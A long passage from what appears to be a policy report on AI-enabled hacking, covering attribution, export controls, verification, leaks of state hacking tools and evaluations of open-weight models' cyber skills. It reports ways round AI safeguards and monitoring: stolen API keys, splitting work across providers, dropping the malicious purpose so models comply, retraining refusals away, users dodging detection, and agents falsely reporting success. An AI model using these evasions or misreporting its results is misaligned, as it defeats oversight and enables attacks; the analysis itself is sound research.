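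The numbers that follow are illustrative. If g is 10 and c is 40, p must exceed 10/40, or 25%, so the victim doesn't need to catch every attacker. But p also depends on whether the victim is willing to punish the attackers it identifies. If it identifies 80% of attackers and punishes 30% of those, p is 24% and the attack is still worthwhile. Punishing 40% of them would raise p to 32%, which is enough to deter the attack.

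Better forensics cannot make up for a weak penalty, because an attacker who gains more than the penalty takes away still benefits even when punishment is certain. Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from improving attribution alone, and do better by reducing what attackers gain or raising what they lose. For example, the American response was restrained after the theft of personal information about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese", and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

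Exposure alone can disrupt hacking operations. The operators of Careto, an espionage program, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report in 2014. After an American company exposed another PLA unit in February 2013, the activity the company had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160. These interruptions inconvenienced the hackers, but their governments could tolerate them.

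### The cost of false accusations

A victim that acts on weaker evidence is more likely to punish its attacker, but it will also punish more innocent states. Suppose two states sign a pact limiting AI agents and both keep it. A monitor checks every month, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation. If every report leads to punishment, the first wrongful punishment will come after 20 months on average (1/0.05), and there is about a 46% chance that it will come within a year (1 − 0.95^12). A state that is punished despite keeping its promise has good reason to leave the pact.

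The states could require confirmation from a second monitor. If both monitors have the same 5% error rate and make their mistakes independently, they will both be wrong in only 0.25% of months, and the expected wait before that happens rises to 400 months, or about 33 years. But requiring both to agree would also let more real violations pass. If each detects 80% of violations, both will detect only 64%. With a 40% chance of punishment after detection, the probability that a violation is punished, p, falls from 32% to just under 26%, barely above the 25% required in the earlier example.

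Real investigators also share sources and can fall for the same trick. Two companies that both relied on the forged Olympic header would have confirmed each other's mistake. Baliga and colleagues show that seeking too much certainty can weaken deterrence, since a government that expects near-proof may stop acting on evidence it once considered sufficient. But they don't recommend retaliating more after every attack, and find that a milder response can be best when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

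### What a model provider can see

Unlike a victim, a company that hosts a model on its own servers can see what attackers write to the model, the tools they are still developing and the targets they have not yet reached.

Such records exposed the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, and they can also help identify individuals. In one of its 2026 cases, Anthropic investigated a group that had targeted about fifty organisations and concluded that its Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. It is less clear whom the group was working for. Its agents surveyed foreign governments' networks and collected material that an intelligence service would want, but the members' hands-on intrusions were mostly against victims inside China. The members might have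 been working for the state, hoping to impress it or stealing for themselves.

Logs can also point to the wrong person. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the attack traffic with the real owners' traffic. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* warns that attackers can also divide their work among several providers, so that each sees only fragments that look like ordinary security testing. And because a model's reports of success are sometimes false, a provider needs evidence from the victim to confirm what the agent did.

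A government may not accept such evidence anyway. Most outsiders cannot inspect a company's logs, and China would probably reject an accusation from an American AI company, as it rejected the accusation made in 2015. The same company is unlikely to publish evidence of an American intelligence operation on its service, so provider logs will expose some countries' hackers more than others'.

Investigators can also obtain prompts from attackers' own computers, but only if the attackers have secured them badly. The security group Cisco Talos has collected prompts this way from computers running Claude Code, Gemini and similar tools, according to *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026).

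### Clues that agents remove

When attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider has a log of what it did. Investigators then depend mostly on evidence from the victim's systems, and agents make several of the usual clues there less useful.

| Clue to a human team | What an agent changes | What a hosted provider's logs may add |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | It can work while its operators sleep | When people logged in to give instructions |
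| Familiar code | It can rebuild tools for each operation, and many groups use the same model | Who asked for the tool |
| Language | It can write fluently in many languages | The language of the operators' prompts |
| Level of skill | One person can do what once took a team | How much the operator understands |
| Reused servers | Little, since stolen data still has to go somewhere | Addresses of servers not yet in use |
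| Choice of target | Little, as long as people choose | Targets the attackers never reached |

An attacker's skill was once one of the better clues to its sponsor. Stuxnet required such detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, and such expensive testing, that only a few governments could have built it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the study of 832 banned accounts, found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical skill and the rest of their danger score. The group behind the 2025 campaign used 30 known techniques, fewer than some low-risk users. The study measured danger, not attribution, but an investigator who takes skill as a sign of state backing faces the same difficulty.

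Agents also leave traces of their own. In November 2026 Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The tools used in the attack sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous evidence (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu 2026) describes a ransomware attack in which investigators could tell which parts a person had carried out and which an agent had. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen 2026) reconstructs an operation against a Vietnamese government server, from reconnaissance to attacks on passwords and web applications.

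The traces an attack leaves are better evidence of how it worked than of who ordered it. Signs that an attacker speaks Russian, for example, don't distinguish criminals from spies or show who gave the orders. If thousands of people download the same attack framework, investigators can use its traces to identify the software but not the person using it. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is already making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

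### More attacks than investigators can handle

Attacks that take little effort could overwhelm investigators even if each one could be traced. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Long before such agents existed, Rid and Buchanan noted that victims often don't investigate when they see no serious damage.

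Suppose investigators can handle 50 cases a year and identify the attacker in 80% of them. If there are 100 attacks a year, they identify the attacker in 40%. If there are 500, they do so in 8%, even though their methods are just as good. AI could help them investigate more cases, and one investigation can solve many attacks by the same operator, as in the Acronis case. The outlook is worse if agents bring in many new attackers.

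New attackers also make it easier for existing ones to escape suspicion. In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one attacker becomes more active, the victim suspects it more and the others less, which encourages the others to attack too. An agreement that restrained only the United States and China could therefore leave both facing more attacks from criminals and other states, which now have more suspects to hide among. To show the scale, Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts.

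### Evidence that would settle the question

Published cases cannot yet show whether agents help investigators or attackers more, because providers report only the operations they catch, and an untraced attack that used a local model does not appear in any report.

A controlled test could measure how much harder AI agents make it to trace attacks. Ten teams could break into the same cyber range, first by hand and then with the same AI agent. Investigators would see only the evidence on the victim's network and try to match each intrusion to a team. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time. If investigators correctly matched 60% of the manual intrusions but only 15% of the agents', using the same agent would have removed most of the habits that distinguish the teams. Repeating the test with the AI provider's logs would show how much the logs improve the matching.

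For real attacks, companies and governments could record whether the model was hosted or local, who first noticed the intrusion, and how long it took to identify the machine, the operator and the sponsor. They should also record accusations that later proved wrong. If investigators identified sponsors sooner and more often as agents spread, provider logs would be helping them more than the loss of clues was hurting them. If more investigations identified only the machine, the reverse would be true.

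Averages could still mislead, because attackers choose their tools. Suppose p is 40% with a hosted model and 15% with a local one, while g is 10 and c is 40 as before. A hosted attack is no longer worthwhile, so the attacker switches to a local model. But if the local model is weak enough to cut the gain to 5, the threshold falls to 12.5% and the local attack isn't worthwhile either. Provider logs can therefore deter a careful attacker only while open-weight models are much less useful for hacking than hosted ones, and open-weight models lag hosted ones by only months.

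## Whether a rule can separate attack tools from defence tools

A ban on attack tools would avoid much of the difficulty of tracing attacks, because inspectors could look for the tools before anyone used them. Many states have accepted such bans for chemical weapons and landmines, but they have agreed on almost none for hacking, and the UN norms leave states free to build and keep malicious tools. This is mainly because attackers and defenders need much the same tools.

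A researcher who reports a vulnerability usually has to prove that it is real. The best proof is a short program, called a proof of concept, that triggers the flaw. The software's maintainers run it to see the problem, write a fix and run it again to check that the fix works. An attacker can start from the same program. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company's record of a flaw that its models have found in open-source software includes steps to reproduce the flaw and a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept. Some proofs only crash a program, and turning a crash into reliable control can take much more work. But professional testers often need reliable control too, since their clients want to know how far an intruder could get.

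### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that security firms use to imitate intruders. A client hires a team to break into its network, and the team installs an implant called Beacon, which connects to the team's server, carries out commands and helps the team reach other machines. The client then learns whether its staff would notice an intruder. Beacon has to be good at avoiding detection, or the client would learn little from the test.

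Criminals and spies want the same features in Cobalt Strike as the security testers it is made for. Its maker, Fortra, vets customers, but ransomware gangs use pirated copies, and the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation used its Beacon software. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and an association of health-care organisations obtained an American court order against pirated copies. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies to hosting companies, which took down 593 of them within a week. The police left the product itself on sale. A ban would have hurt the testers most, because the criminals were already using the tool illegally.

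### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have tried to define attack tools by what they do. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports of them under their own laws. In December 2013 they added items related to "intrusion software", mainly because they were concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

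Software counted as intrusion software if its makers had specially designed or modified it to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the way a program normally runs so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The controls applied to products that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

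The European Union adopted the controls in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015), which considered the definition too broad. On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The bureau said the rule would cover products for testing networks and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that contained or supported zero-day exploits, and could ask applicants for source code.

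The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*, Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The company feared that the rule would cover emails, instant messages and entries in bug-tracking systems, and argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug. Others objected that the rule inaccurately described what it was meant to control, burdened legitimate business and could cripple security research.

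Privacy International disagreed. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls did not restrict people from researching, developing or selling exploits, and cited a clarification the bureau had issued within weeks of the draft. This reading had some basis because intrusion software itself was not on the list. But the draft expressly mentioned proprietary research, and a company facing penalties for a mistake would probably have applied for a licence or kept quiet about a flaw it had found.

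Google (2015) had argued that only the Wassenaar members together could correct the scope of the controls. The United States came to the same conclusion. It dropped the draft and returned to the group in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the changes that members published in December 2017:

| Problem with the 2013 text | Change in 2017 |
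|---|---|
| It covered too many legitimate security products | The controls on hardware and software now refer to "command and control" |
| It could restrict researchers who share details of flaws | Technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident is exempt |
| It could cover ordinary updating tools | Products limited to basic updates and upgrades are exempt |

The United States issued its own version in October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, 2022), more than eight years after the original agreement.

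### From function to permission

The American rule of 2021 also added a test based on how the software will be used rather than what it does. Companies can export the listed products to most countries without a licence, with extra limits on some government and private buyers. They lose this exemption if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system "without authorization by the owner".

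People judge Cobalt Strike this way. Installing Beacon is a test if the owner has given permission and a crime otherwise. The code may be identical in both cases, so a definition based on function cannot separate the two uses. The 2013 definition failed mainly for this reason, and more careful drafting could only reduce the number of mistakes.

A test of permission is hard to enforce because customers can lie about their plans and exporters have limited means of checking. It works best for companies that sell an expensive product to a few known buyers, as spyware vendors do. The American regulations do not apply to published software, so the test does little to restrict tools that anyone can download, including many of the attack frameworks that criminals now combine with AI.

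### The verification dilemma

Even if states agreed on a definition, they would struggle to check that others were complying. Suppose two rivals promise to keep no more than 20 zero-days each. An inspector who sees the other side's exploits can pass the details to the software's makers, who will fix the flaws. The inspector's government could also use the details to protect its own networks or copy the exploits. But if the inspected state reveals only a number, nobody can tell whether it has 20 exploits or 200. Unlike missiles, exploits can become useless once inspectors have seen them, which is one reason Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on military hacking agents could work.

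Cryptography offers a partial solution, and Anthropic already uses it for the flaws its models find. It publishes a hash of each record before revealing the details. Once the record is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same information when it published the hash.

Each state could publish a hash whenever it found a zero-day and promise to reveal the flaw within, say, a year. This would help an honest state prove its restraint, because others could check whether it had met the deadline for every flaw it declared. But they could not detect a flaw it never declared, and until the deadline they could not tell the hash of a real exploit from the hash of a meaningless file.

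### One model for writing, repairing and attacking software

AI models are even harder to classify than exploits, because the same model can write a program, repair it and break into it. Finding a flaw and fixing it both require understanding how the code's behaviour differs from what the programmer intended. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of flaws models could find on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Maintainers now receive better bug reports as a result, but attackers can use the same skill.

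A ban on this capability would therefore ban the best general models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie 2026) comes close to such a rule. Its definition of AI weaponization covers any system that can already produce zero-day exploits, whatever the developer intended. By that standard, several models that companies use for everyday programming are weapons. The definition may help in deciding which models to test, but a ban based on it would repeat the mistake of 2013 on a much larger scale.

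Companies that host models try to separate uses rather than tools. They vet users, as Anthropic does with its access tiers, and filter requests. Both methods let some attackers through and turn some defenders away.

A hypothetical example shows why filters block so much harmless work. Suppose a provider receives a million security requests, 1% of them from attackers, and its filter stops 95% of the attackers' requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The filter stops 9,500 malicious requests and misses 500. It also blocks 49,500 harmless ones, so about 84% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A stricter filter would catch more of the 500 but turn away more defenders, as happened with Fable 5 in July.

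A filter also cannot verify that a system's owner has given permission, which is why the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign could pose as testers. Vetting users addresses permission more directly, but an approved user can still lie about a particular job or lose control of an account. The provider can be most confident of permission when the customer controls the software, as when maintainers ask Anthropic to scan their own projects. A tester who works on other people's networks can offer only the client's statement that the work is authorised.

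### Flaws found and flaws fixed

If rules cannot keep these skills from attackers, it matters whether attackers or defenders benefit more from them. Defenders have one natural advantage in that they can search their own software for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software shows how well this is working.

The security company VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries in the ledger as of 2 November 2026. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Another 193 were waiting to be reported, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since September.

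These figures understate the repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used only the entries with the status "fixed". A message on the security site Openwall (2026) put Anthropic's broader count at 97 in May, and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put it at 421 in September.

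| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | about 1,900 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | about 18% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in the two months to November, but reports arrived much faster and the backlog more than doubled.

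Some of that backlog is not dangerous. No outside security firm had checked 3,225 of the reports that maintainers received, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 6,400 of almost 38,000. People still have to do this sorting, and too few are available to do it.

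A delay is most dangerous if attackers find the same flaws in the meantime. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others had found at least some of them independently. This is better evidence than the many duplicates, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that others are finding the same flaws, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" for repeats of its own findings. VulnCheck has so far counted attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, but it can count only attacks that someone noticed.

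Large companies seem to be coping better, and the ledger leaves out the repairs they make to their own products. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Finding flaws with AI probably favours defenders who have paid staff to check reports and write fixes. It has helped volunteers less, and their code often runs inside those same companies' products.

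### Counting chips and training runs

AI may be easier to inspect than older hacking tools in one respect. Someone can write an exploit on a laptop, but training a leading model takes many specialised chips. An American executive order of 2023 applied special rules to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold, while 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days. A facility of that size uses a lot of electricity and leaves purchase records, so a government would find it hard to hide.

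| What inspectors might check | Can they check it? | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored exploits | Only by seeing them, which ruins them | Anything undeclared |
| Chips and data centres | Yes, with access and sales records | What the chips are calculating |
| Large training runs | Probably, from the use of chips and power | Smaller or more efficient runs |
| A model's hacking skill | Yes, on a cyber range | Models the owner does not present |
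| Finished models | No, since a model is a set of files | Copies held elsewhere |

Testing a model's hacking skill largely avoids the verification dilemma, since inspectors could watch it attack a simulated network without receiving the model. The British government's tests already work much like this. But inspectors could not tell from the test what the owner does with the model later.

Gupta and Reddie argue that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls. Ukraine's armed forces use far smaller models on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as a leading chip. Neither case involves a hacking agent, but a specialised one could likewise fall below a threshold based on computing power. Political support for such thresholds has also been weak. The United States introduced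 a broad framework for controlling chips and model weights in January 2025, and within four months announced that it would withdraw the framework. That December it approved sales of powerful chips to selected Chinese customers.

An inspector who counts chips also learns little about attacks that use an existing model. Runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy use far too little computing to stand out from a data centre's ordinary work.

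### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Several proposals for AI inspections borrow from nuclear agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and finds that some treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. The comparison is reasonable in terms of supply, because few companies can make the chips and governments can track them.

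Civilian and military uses are easier to separate for uranium than for AI models. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Inspectors can measure the difference, and further enrichment takes time and equipment. No comparable measurement separates a model for repairing software from one for attacking it. An operator can switch from one use to the other by typing a new instruction, so even a perfect inspection would give other states no warning. Models can also be copied, unlike uranium.

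A limit on training may also face a political obstacle. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could say the same of a training limit that took effect while American companies were ahead. Hatz cites the argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

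Inspections would also have to reassure states that other countries will keep their promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a country may make a promise sincerely and still break it once AI has made the country much more powerful or new leaders have taken over. States could partly address this concern by agreeing to limit the size of training runs and inspecting data centres regularly. But the limit would apply to models for medicine and ordinary programming as well as models for hacking. Governments would probably accept so broad a limit only if they feared the most powerful models in general, not just their use by hackers.

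## Whether restricted hacking tools stay with those who made them

A promise to use a hacking tool carefully does not bind the criminals or hostile state that may get the tool if it leaks. Leakage, in which a state's or company's restricted hacking capability passes to criminals, rivals or the public, has happened to some of the best-funded intelligence agencies in the world. For AI agents, leakage limits how long staged access can protect anyone and how much a deal between two governments could achieve.

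### EternalBlue and the 59-day-old patch

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built an exploit called EternalBlue. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing, the feature that lets computers on a network open each other's files. An attacker could send specially formed messages to a vulnerable computer and run code on it without a password or anyone clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

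In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools and offering others for sale. According to the same newspaper, the NSA feared that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools and warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Age of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 days |
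| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 days |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 days |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 days |

WannaCry was ransomware that used EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within days. Estimates of the damage run up to $4 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, limited the damage by registering a web address that the malware checked before encrypting files. Once the address existed, most copies stopped. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

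NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and it spread from those companies to their foreign partners. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russia's military for the attack. So within 11 weeks of the leak, two of America's rivals had apparently used an American exploit in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

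The patch protected only the computers on which it had been installed. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, although the health service's digital agency had told them in March and April to install the patch. Most of the infected hospital computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Hospitals often delay updates because a restart interrupts care and an update can stop a scanner or a records system from working. A smaller number of the infected computers ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft offered the public a patch only after the attack began.

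NotPetya could also infect patched computers, because it collected passwords from the memory of each machine it entered and used them to log in to others. Suppose a company has patched all but 20 of its 1,000 computers against EternalBlue. If an administrator has recently logged in to one of those 20, the malware may be able to reach the whole network.

### Four ways a state loses its tools

EternalBlue's escape is the best-known case, but nobody has publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got it. Investigators know more about some other leaks.

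In 2016, Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked on the CIA's hacking tools, stole a collection of the agency's hacking documents. WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency could not tell how much he had taken. It also found that the CIA might never have known about the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files.

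A state can also lose a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked group it calls Buckeye had begun attacking organisations with a version of an NSA implant in March 2016, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published the original. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool from traffic it captured during an American attack. American prosecutors charged three alleged members of the group in the 2017 Boyusec case, but someone was still using Buckeye's exploit program in 2018. Capturing a tool this way doesn't require a spy or a break-in, so the original owner may not notice the loss.

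Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its closest allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight of its components and selling them to a Russian broker, who paid him about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. L3Harris put its loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. Williams was authorised to access what he stole, so better protection against outsiders would not have stopped him.

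Commercial spyware exploits also pass from one user to another. Google's threat researchers described the clearest case in March 2026. Coruna, a set of 23 exploits for iPhones running software from 2019 to the end of 2023, first appeared in early 2025, when a spyware company's customer used it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year Chinese-speaking criminals were using it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the exploits changed hands, but suspected an active second-hand market. Former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. If they are right, a government tool reached criminals less than a year after its first known use.

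These leaks became known because somebody published the tools or used them carelessly. A state that steals a rival's exploit and uses it sparingly may never attract attention, so the known cases are a minimum.

### The same routes for AI models

AI companies face similar risks, but a stolen model gives the thief something different from a stolen exploit and leaves the owner with different options.

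| How state tools escaped | Equivalent for an AI model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of files (Vault 7) | Theft of the model's weights | Nothing to the stolen copy |
| Capture and rebuilding (Buckeye) | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Block the accounts that collect them |
| Sale by an insider (Trenchant) | An employee sells weights or training methods | Prosecute the seller |
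| Resale of an exploit (Coruna) | Customers share or sell access | Cancel the access |

Theft of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would be the most serious loss, because the thief could run the model without supervision. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. LLaMA was not dangerous, but the episode shows that staged access works badly when users receive the model itself. Keeping the weights on the company's own servers is safer, but in a 2024 study RAND listed 38 ways to attack such a system and judged that developers could not yet withstand the most capable states.

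A large model's size gives it some protection against theft. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy it in under seven hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copying takes nearly 28 days, which gives security staff much more time to notice. The thief also needs roughly a dozen of the largest AI chips to run one copy, whereas EternalBlue ran on an ordinary laptop. Stolen weights would therefore probably help states and well-funded gangs first.

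### The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

Access to a model is easier to steal than its weights. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would receive Mythos Preview, members of a private Discord forum began using it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined this person's credentials with information from a breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to find the model's address. Members showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, and the story appeared two weeks after the group gained access.

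The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The incident therefore caused no known harm, but it required no special skill, and Anthropic's monitoring apparently did not stop people who regularly used the model for ordinary work.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought such a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. A hypothetical calculation supports him. If 3,000 people have access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing or losing it in a given month, the chance that at least one of them will do so is about 26% in that month and 83% within six months. Lindner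 also said that China must already have breached the model if a Discord group could. That is a guess. Intelligence services may try harder than hobbyists, but nobody has published evidence that they succeeded.

A leak of this kind does less lasting damage than the loss of EternalBlue did. Anthropic can cancel the credentials and move the model, leaving the unauthorized users with only the answers they saved. But each new member of Glasswing, while protecting more software, adds people who might share a password.

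### Imitation and independent development

Developers can also build a similar capability without breaking in anywhere, through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This resembles what Buckeye did with captured traffic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training would explain why the model does well on general tests but much worse on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for exploits, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain few examples to learn from.

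If that is right, the filters protect against imitators as well as attackers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed more broadly that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an example.

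A developer can teach a model to hack without anyone else's answers. The model can improve by trial and error, and Z.ai let GLM-5.3, a later model, practise on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). American companies have also caught up with one another without leaks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that on 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, the UK AI Security Institute published comparable scores for a second developer's model, 71.4% against 68.6% on expert-level tasks.

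Independent development by competitors sets AI hacking agents apart from state tools more than any of the break-ins do. Two agencies sometimes discover the same flaw, but one agency's success does not make it likely that every competitor will have an equivalent exploit within months. AI companies, by contrast, are all trying to build models that program better, and hacking ability has tended to come with programming ability.

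### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models make this spread public and permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute, measured how long they take to match closed models. The institute gave two leading open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from work for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with over ten years of experience. The institute then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and looked for the earliest closed models with similar results.

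On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

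The range results are weaker evidence because they come from only a few networks, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long job rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The comparison also does not cover the large improvement from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models had caught up with the closed models of February, but the institute did not assume that they would catch up with those of April as quickly.

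The open models were cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, and the institute ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs could differ. An attacker may prefer V4-Pro for simple jobs even if it fails more often, because 44 attempts with it cost about as much as one with Opus 4.5.

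Safeguards hardly slowed the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers just asked again. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit in CAISI's ten technical tasks. An attacker therefore only had to leave out the malicious purpose. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals by retraining the model.

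UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and it gives credit for each stage of an exploit, up to running any code the attacker chooses.

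| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, best success rate | none | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models, yet it completed a network attack that no model had finished before April. Judged by its best run, it was about three months behind. The lag was longer for full exploits, which the American models could already produce and Kimi K3 never managed. An attacker with time to repeat failed attempts will care more about the best run, while one who needs a working browser exploit will care more about the lag in full exploits.

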